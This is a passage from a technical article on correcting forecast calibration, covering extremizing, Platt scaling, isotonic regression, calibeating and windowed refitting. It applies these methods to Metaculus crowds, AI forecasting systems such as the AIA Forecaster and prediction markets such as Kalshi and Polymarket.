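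Sevilla replied that two attempts hardly amounted to a search, and that a factor of 1.5 also worked on the most recent 330 questions. Sevilla added that extremizing had a long academic tradition and was plausible because forecasters have different information. Sevilla also expected a community's confidence to change gradually, so a factor fitted to the last 100 resolved questions should work for the next 100. Sevilla gave it about a 70% chance of beating the plain average.

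Simon M tested this proposal by repeatedly fitting the factor to the previous 100 questions and using it on later ones. Over roughly the last 200 questions, the fitted factor did only marginally better than the plain log-odds average, and the two were almost indistinguishable. Simon M saw no basis for the 70% figure and offered to bet at those odds. However, Simon M found the argument from gradual change the most persuasive of Sevilla's reasons, because the community had taken about five years to lose most of its underconfidence.

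Simon M observed that Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance of yes, which suggests a negative intercept, but Sevilla's most accurate formula had a positive one. Both findings can be right, because extremizing from 50% can lower forecasts too much overall on a site where most questions resolve no. Neither of them fitted a and b together, which would have shown which sign the intercept needed.

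### How many questions a slope needs

Simon M's test covered too few questions to settle the dispute, as the sampling error of a fitted slope shows. Suppose a calibrated forecaster says 20% on half the questions and 80% on the other half. The log odds are −1.386 and 1.386, and the variance of each outcome is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. For logistic regression on n independent questions, this gives

standard error of b = 1/√(n × 0.16 × 1.386²) ≈ 1.80/√n

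The standard error of the fitted slope is 0.33 with 30 questions, 0.18 with 100 and 0.06 with 1,000. So with 100 questions, about a third of calibrated forecasters would get a slope below 0.82 or above 1.18 by chance. Forecasts nearer 50% contain less information about the slope, so for a forecaster who says only 40% and 60%, the standard error with 100 questions is 0.50.

A noisy slope can still be worth using if the forecasts are bad enough. Let I stand for 0.16 × 1.386² ≈ 0.31, the information about the slope in one question. Correcting with a slope b′ when the true slope is b worsens the expected log score by approximately

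½·I·(b′ − b)²

per question, compared with using b itself. Leaving the forecasts alone means b′ = 1, which costs ½·I·(b − 1)². A fitted slope misses b by a random amount whose mean square is the standard error squared, so fitting costs ½·I·(standard error)² on average. Fitting b therefore improves the expected log score only if the true b differs from 1 by more than its standard error.

Because the squared standard error is 1/(n·I), the average loss from fitting simplifies to 1/(2n), whatever the spread of the forecasts. With 100 questions, that loss is 0.005. If the true slope is 1.2, a perfect correction would gain about 0.005, so the loss from fitting would roughly cancel the gain.

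The benefit of even a perfect correction would be hard to detect. With a true slope of 1.2, the difference between corrected and uncorrected log scores has a standard deviation of about 0.10 on a single question. Averaged over 200 questions, the difference has a standard error of 0.007, more than the expected gain of 0.005. The expected gain would reach twice its standard error only after about 1,400 questions. Simon M's near tie is therefore to be expected whether the factor had stopped mattering or a modest correction was still worthwhile.

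On Sevilla's 899 questions, the factor of 1.55 improved the log score by 0.020. Choosing the factor on the same questions exaggerates the gain by only about 1/899, or 0.001, if the questions are independent, so overfitting can't explain most of the improvement. The change in the community after 2020 is a more serious objection than overfitting.

The 64 AI questions are a much shorter record. Metaculus staff simulated the questions' outcomes on the assumption that the Community Prediction was perfectly calibrated, and nearly a quarter of the simulations gave a Brier score worse than the actual 0.207. They concluded that they had too little data to reject perfect calibration, but did not claim that the forecasts were calibrated.

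These calculations treat every question as independent, but several questions may depend on the same election or war. If 100 questions consist of 20 groups of five, and the questions in each group have the same forecast and always resolve the same way, the record contains only 20 independent outcomes, and the standard error is 0.40 instead of 0.18. Most related questions are less strongly correlated than this, so the true standard error usually falls between the two.

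The simplest remedy is to fit fewer parameters. With n questions, each fitted parameter worsens the expected log score by about 1/(2n), so fixing the intercept of the two-parameter curve at 0 halves the penalty. With 100 questions, this improves the expected score by about 0.005, which is worthwhile unless the crowd leans noticeably towards yes or no.

An analyst can also shrink the fitted slope towards 1, using

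corrected slope = 1 + w·(fitted slope − 1), with w = τ²/(τ² + standard error²)

Here τ is the typical distance between 1 and the true slopes of comparable forecasters. If τ is 0.2, a fitted slope of 1.4 shrinks to 1.11 with 30 questions, 1.22 with 100 and 1.37 with 1,000. (The hierarchical model of the ACES volunteers also shrank each person's curve, but towards the group's.) Shrinkage makes fitting safer on short records, though τ has to be estimated from other forecasters or chosen by judgment.

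The fairest way to test any correction method is chronologically. The analyst fits the correction to questions resolved by a certain date, applies it to forecasts made after that date, then moves the date forward and repeats. Unlike random cross-validation, this keeps later outcomes out of the fitting. It can also reveal errors that fade over time, which more data from the same earlier period would not.

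### When the error changes

Platt scaling and isotonic regression both assume that new forecasts resemble the ones in the record. Kuleshov and Ermon (2017), in *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary*, point out that both can fail when this assumption is wrong. Their example is a system that estimates disease risk for one patient after another while seasonal outbreaks change who falls ill.

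The usual response is to fit the correction only to a window of the latest questions and refit it as new ones resolve. A short window follows changes quickly but gives a noisy slope, while a long window gives a steadier slope that lags behind the true one. Suppose a crowd's true slope falls steadily from 1.5 to 1.0 over 900 questions. At the end, a fit to all 900 gives a slope of about 1.25 because it averages over the whole decline. A fit to the last 100 lags by 0.03 but has a standard error of 0.18. The best window is about 280 questions, with a lag of 0.08 and a standard error of 0.11, for a typical total error of 0.13.

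Even the best window leaves a sizeable error in this example, and in practice nobody knows the rate of change in advance. Questions that take a long time to resolve make the problem worse, because a window can include only resolved questions.

Another approach doesn't require the error to be stable. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) propose replacing each forecast with how often the event happened all the previous times the forecaster gave that probability. If a forecaster has said 70% ten times and the event happened four of those times, the next 70% becomes 40%. The first time a forecaster gives a particular probability, there is no history, so any replacement will do.

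Foster and Hart prove that this rule beats the original Brier score by at least the original calibration error, apart from a term that shrinks with time:

new Brier score ≤ old Brier score − calibration error + k·(ln t + 1)/t

Here t is the number of forecasts so far and k is the number of different probabilities the forecaster uses. The guarantee holds for every sequence of forecasts and outcomes, even one designed to defeat the rule. For each group of identical forecasts, the proof compares the average of earlier outcomes, which the rule uses, with the average of all outcomes, which a perfect correction in hindsight would use. The two averages converge, and the total extra loss from using the first instead of the second grows only with the logarithm of t.

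This guarantee has little practical value on short sequences. For a forecaster who uses the eleven probabilities from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, the last term is 0.62 after 100 forecasts, 0.087 after 1,000 and 0.011 after 10,000. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, so a term of 0.62 makes the bound useless. Foster and Hart also show that no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than (ln t)/t.

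Calibeating's average penalty is smaller than its worst-case penalty, but it can still exceed the benefit. The earlier hypothetical forecaster, with 200 questions and four probabilities, had a Brier score of 0.164 and a calibration error of 0.0068. If the observed frequencies are the true ones, calibeating from the first question onwards gives an expected score of about 0.171, which is worse than no correction. It would need about 500 questions to do as well as no correction. Platt scaling needs fewer because its two parameters combine evidence from all four probabilities, while calibeating estimates a separate correction for each.

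Kuleshov and Ermon's online method divides the forecasts into intervals and runs a separate self-correcting forecaster in each. They prove that the results become approximately calibrated and remain almost as accurate as the originals, again without assuming that the data are stable. Splitting the record among the intervals slows this convergence, so the method also needs a long sequence.

Calibeating may also fail to track a changing error closely, because it gives old outcomes as much weight as new ones. Suppose events given 80% happen 90% of the time for 500 forecasts and then 70% of the time for another 500. Over the whole record they happen 80% of the time, so the calibration error is zero and calibeating is not guaranteed to improve the forecasts. When the true frequency falls to 70%, the rule is still replacing 80% with about 90%.

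## AI forecasters and prediction markets, 2024 to 2026

A language model can answer thousands of forecasting questions in a few days, so researchers can soon build the long record needed to fit a correction. They can also get a record immediately by running the model on questions that resolved after its training data ends. But developers soon replace each model, and the new one may make different errors.

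### Hedging and the AIA Forecaster

The first corrections to AI forecasts were for hedging towards 50%. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe models that give 60% when the true probability is about 85%. They suspect that models learn to hedge from training on human ratings of their answers. Changing the prompt did little to reduce hedging. In one example, OpenAI's o3 model forecast whether César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, from which the model estimated a 0.13% chance per week of someone breaking it, or about 0.6% over the month. It then allowed for unknowns and answered 97%. A slope of √3 would raise that to 99.8%.

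The AIA Forecaster, built at Bridgewater AIA Labs, runs ten copies of a model that search the news independently. A supervisor model looks for disagreements among them and runs further searches to settle them. The supervisor's revised forecast replaces the average of the ten forecasts only when the supervisor reports high confidence in the change. The last step is Platt scaling with intercept a = 0 and slope b = √3, the factor from Neyman and Roughgarden's worst-case analysis.

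Alur and colleagues compared several corrections on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that draws on prediction markets and on data series such as share prices. The uncorrected average of the ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140.

| Correction | b fixed at √3 | Fitted to the same benchmark | Fitted to another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
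| Average log odds, then multiply | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line in probabilities | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

For the middle column, they fitted each curve to all the questions but one and tested it on the one left out. Platt scaling kept about half of its gain when the record came from another benchmark, and isotonic regression kept about a seventh. A more flexible curve fits more of the peculiarities of its record, so it loses more of its gain when the questions change. The slope of √3, which was not fitted to any data, beat both transferred curves and came within 0.0005 of the slope fitted to the benchmark itself. If anything, this comparison favors the fitted slope, because the questions all date from July 2024 and a forecaster working then would not have known the other outcomes used to fit it.

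The gain from scaling may be smaller than the table suggests. The complete system, including the supervisor, also scores 0.1076, and the supervisor's forecasts score 0.1125 before scaling. If the scaled forecasts in the table include the supervisor's work, scaling contributed 0.0049 rather than 0.0064. Most of the improvement came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%. Scaling hardly changes forecasts near 50%, and those near 0 or 100% have little room to improve.

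Metaculus reported a larger benefit for the bots in its 2025 tournaments, where recalibration improved the Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016.

When a record is made from past questions rather than live ones, search engines sometimes return pages updated after the supposed forecast date, and these can give away the answer. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of their search results gave away the answer. With one of OpenAI's open-weight models, leaks affected 57% of a second benchmark, so they disregarded the model's excellent score.

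Leaks can also distort a fitted slope. Suppose a calibrated model says 80% on 100 past questions, including 20 where it has already seen that the event happened. About 84 of the events happen, which implies a slope of 1.2. On live questions, where nothing leaks, the true slope is 1, so the correction makes the forecasts overconfident.

### Models with other errors

A year later, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested the same slope on a newer model in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a search tool and 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. Multiplying the log odds of its forecasts by √3 worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The two studies share an author and a laboratory, so a difference in method between rival groups is unlikely to explain the conflicting results.

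The AIA Forecaster scales a combination of ten answers to each question, while Yuan and colleagues scaled a single answer, which doesn't need the part of the correction that makes up for averaging. The model and the questions also differed. The prompt for GPT-5.1 included a warning that its score would penalise overconfidence, which should have encouraged hedging and made scaling by √3 more useful.

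GPT-5.1's forecasts may still have needed correction despite this result. A slope of √3 raises a forecast of 80% to 91.7%. This improves the expected Brier score only if events forecast at 80% happen more than 85.8% of the time, which is the midpoint of the two forecasts and corresponds to a slope of 1.3. So if the intercept was near 0, the true slope was probably below about 1.3, but it could still have been above 1. Fitting the slope b to earlier questions would have tested this.

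Scaling can also make related forecasts inconsistent. If a model gives each of three candidates a one-third chance, a slope of √3 lowers each chance to 23% and the total from 100% to 69%. In Yuan and colleagues' data, scaling increased the squared inconsistency between forecasts for an event and for its opposite by 61%, but reduced the inconsistency among sets of three or more alternatives by 5%.

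They had more success with a small language model trained to revise groups of related forecasts after reading the reasoning behind them. This lowered the Brier score to 0.1375. A model trained the same way on the questions and probabilities, but without the reasoning, scored 0.1476. Averaging ten answers to each question, without any training, gave 0.1417.

Other models were overconfident from the start. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) asked models directly for probabilities on questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. They fitted corrections to 1,917 questions that resolved between April and July 2025, then tested the corrections on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. They also tested them on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. The table gives Brier scores.

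| Test questions | Model | Uncorrected | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus and Polymarket | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.138 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.142 | 0.137 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.151 | 0.141 |
| | OpenForecaster-8B | 0.157 | 0.141 | 0.139 |
| | Future-as-a-label-32B | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.134 |
| Kalshi | Qwen3-32B | 0.238 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
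| | Qwen3-8B | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.258 |

The corrections worked well on later questions from the same sites, with reductions of 10% to 24% for the four general-purpose models. On Kalshi, they had no effect on one model's forecasts and made the other's worse. A fitted curve reflects how often events happened in its record, so it can mislead on a site with a different mix of questions. Isotonic regression did at least as well as Platt scaling for every model here, but worse on the AIA Forecaster's 498 questions. Both results are consistent with Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's finding that, for classifiers, isotonic regression caught up once the record reached about 1,000 cases.

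OpenForecaster and Future-as-a-label were trained specifically to forecast, mainly on questions generated from news articles. Recalibration improved OpenForecaster about as much as the general-purpose models but barely changed Future-as-a-label. Their training may explain the difference. Future-as-a-label's only training reward was the log score, which rewards calibration. OpenForecaster's training also rewarded accuracy, and most of its questions asked for an answer in words.

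Dai and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the probability p itself, fitting 1/(1 + exp(−Ap − B)), so their A and B are not a slope and intercept in log odds. No values of A and B leave every forecast unchanged, so a model that is already well calibrated can get slightly worse, as Future-as-a-label did, even with a long record. Platt scaling in log odds can leave every forecast unchanged, with intercept a = 0 and slope b = 1.

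Dai and colleagues' method trains a small language model to read each question and the original forecast. The model learns from the outcomes and the distribution of human forecasts. Because its correction depends on the question, it can change the ranking of the forecasts, which a single rising curve cannot do. It brought Claude Sonnet 4's score to 0.125, and on Kalshi it improved Qwen3-32B's score from 0.238 to 0.228. The human crowd scored 0.061 on the Metaculus and Polymarket questions, so the best correction closed only a quarter of the gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and people.

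*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026), which concerns biological hypotheses rather than world events, shows a third kind of error, in which probabilities are too low overall. The models read experimental results and gave the probability that a related hypothesis was true. Half of the hypotheses were true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked them fairly well, but their Brier scores were no better than always saying 50%. Correcting their probabilities requires a positive intercept, even though Igoe and colleagues call the models underconfident, because a slope above 1 would push forecasts below 50% even lower.

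Platt scaling made the untrained models almost as well calibrated as models trained on this task, but they were still worse at ranking true hypotheses above false ones. Given one of each, Claude Opus 5 gave the true one a higher probability about 75% of the time, compared with 82% for the best trained model.

A single model can also make different errors on different kinds of question. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) therefore allows a separate shift for each of ForecastBench's nine sources. In the notation used so far, its correction is

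logit(q) = a + δₛ + b·logit(p)

where δₛ is the offset for source s. The fitting penalises large offsets, so a source with few outcomes stays close to the shared curve. Murphy reports overconfidence on Polymarket questions and underconfidence on those from DBnomics, an economic database. Offsets can't fully repair that pattern, because they move all of a source's forecasts in the same direction. If one source's forecasts are too extreme and another's too cautious, each needs its own slope. The DBnomics forecasts also came from a simple statistical method and not from the language model, so their errors say nothing about hedging by the model.

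For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main model in the study, Murphy found no clear overall gain from either ordinary Platt scaling or the version with offsets, even though the test somewhat favored both methods. It left out one forecast at a time, but forecasts for the same question on other dates could remain in the data used for fitting.

### Comparing AI with people

Whether an AI system beats people can depend on whose forecasts the researchers recalibrate. In *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters* (2024), Phan and colleagues compared their system with a human crowd whose Brier score was 0.0952. The system scored 0.0999 before scaling and 0.0934 after, so it beat the crowd only with the correction. They did not scale the crowd's forecasts. The crowd would have matched the scaled system's score with an improvement of 0.0018. On Sevilla's Metaculus questions, extremizing the average log odds improved its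 score by about 0.005.

The AIA Forecaster's lead over superforecasters also depends on scaling. Before scaling, its supervisor's forecasts scored 0.1125, worse than the 0.1110 of the superforecasters' median forecast. The finished system scored better than both, at 0.1076, but its lead over the superforecasters could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

Alur and colleagues therefore scaled the superforecasters' forecasts too. The best slope for them was 1.72, almost exactly √3, but even with it they still scored worse than the AIA Forecaster did at √3. The comparison favoured the superforecasters, since the researchers chose the superforecasters' slope after seeing the outcomes. Scaling must have improved the superforecasters' score by less than 0.0034, while it improved the AI system's by at least 0.0049. This agrees with the earlier Good Judgment result that fitted corrections add little to superforecasters'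 averages.

By 2026, professional forecasters and bots were close enough in score for such choices to decide the winner. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professionals with the ten best bots on Metaculus questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 their lead had been 20 points.

### Correcting market prices

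A prediction market sells contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If that sum is $1, a price of 80 cents implies a probability of about 80%. Traders can profit by correcting the same errors a recalibrator would look for. If contracts priced at 80 cents paid out 90% of the time, buyers would earn an average of 10 cents per contract before costs, and their purchases would push the price up. Some of the error can remain because traders face fees and have to wait for payment.

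A model also needs less correction when it has market prices. In preliminary tests with the model Kimi K2.5, Murphy measured accuracy on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Near a score of 70, one point equals about 0.006 in Brier score. Ordinary Platt scaling raised the index by 1.48 points when the model worked without market or crowd forecasts and by 0.72 when it had them. With offsets for each source, the gains were 1.80 and 0.98.

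One slope may not suit a whole market. In 2026, researchers found that the slope b on Kalshi varied with the subject, the time left until resolution and the size of the trade. But fitting a separate curve to every combination of these would leave little data for each, making the slopes noisy.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, handle a milder version of this problem by partly pooling the record. They studied 4,974 resolved questions with forecasts from nine sources. Polymarket and Manifold, another prediction market, supplied prices for 2,941 of them, and the rest had forecasts from crowds or statistical models. The procedure leaves every forecast unchanged until 150 questions have resolved across all the sources. After that, it fits one a and b to the whole record and another pair to each source, then combines them:

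b used = [50/(n + 50)]·b for all sources + [n/(n + 50)]·b for this source

Here n is the number of resolved questions from the source, and the same weights apply to a. If the overall slope were 1.1 and Manifold's own slope were 1.4, Manifold's correction would use a slope of 1.25 after 50 of its questions had resolved and 1.34 after 200. Tiwari and colleagues set the thresholds in advance. They also fitted each correction only to outcomes known when the forecast was made, which avoids the main flaw of leave-one-out tests.

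Platt scaling gave a Brier score of 0.07573 over the 4,974 questions, and isotonic regression gave 0.07556. The difference of 0.00017 is too small to matter in practice. Platt scaling used curves adapted to each source, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the curve's shape.

These recalibrated forecasts were the benchmark for a system that combined the outside forecasts with those of four language models. Comparing the system with raw prices could have made an improvement from recalibration alone look like a contribution from the language models. The best language model scored 0.09461 by itself, while the combined system scored 0.07319, 3.35% better than the Platt-scaled forecasts. A small part of this improvement came from recalibrating the combined forecast, which lowered its score from 0.07384 to 0.07319.

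The language models contributed least where many people had already traded or forecast. Their combined weight fell from 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation to 0.03 in the quarter with the most. The combined system improved the Brier score by 0.0037 on Manifold and by 0.0004 on Polymarket, where the confidence interval included zero. Tiwari and colleagues also tested the system on another 1,173 questions, from 2026, that they had kept out of development. The overall gain was 0.0023, and its confidence interval also included zero.
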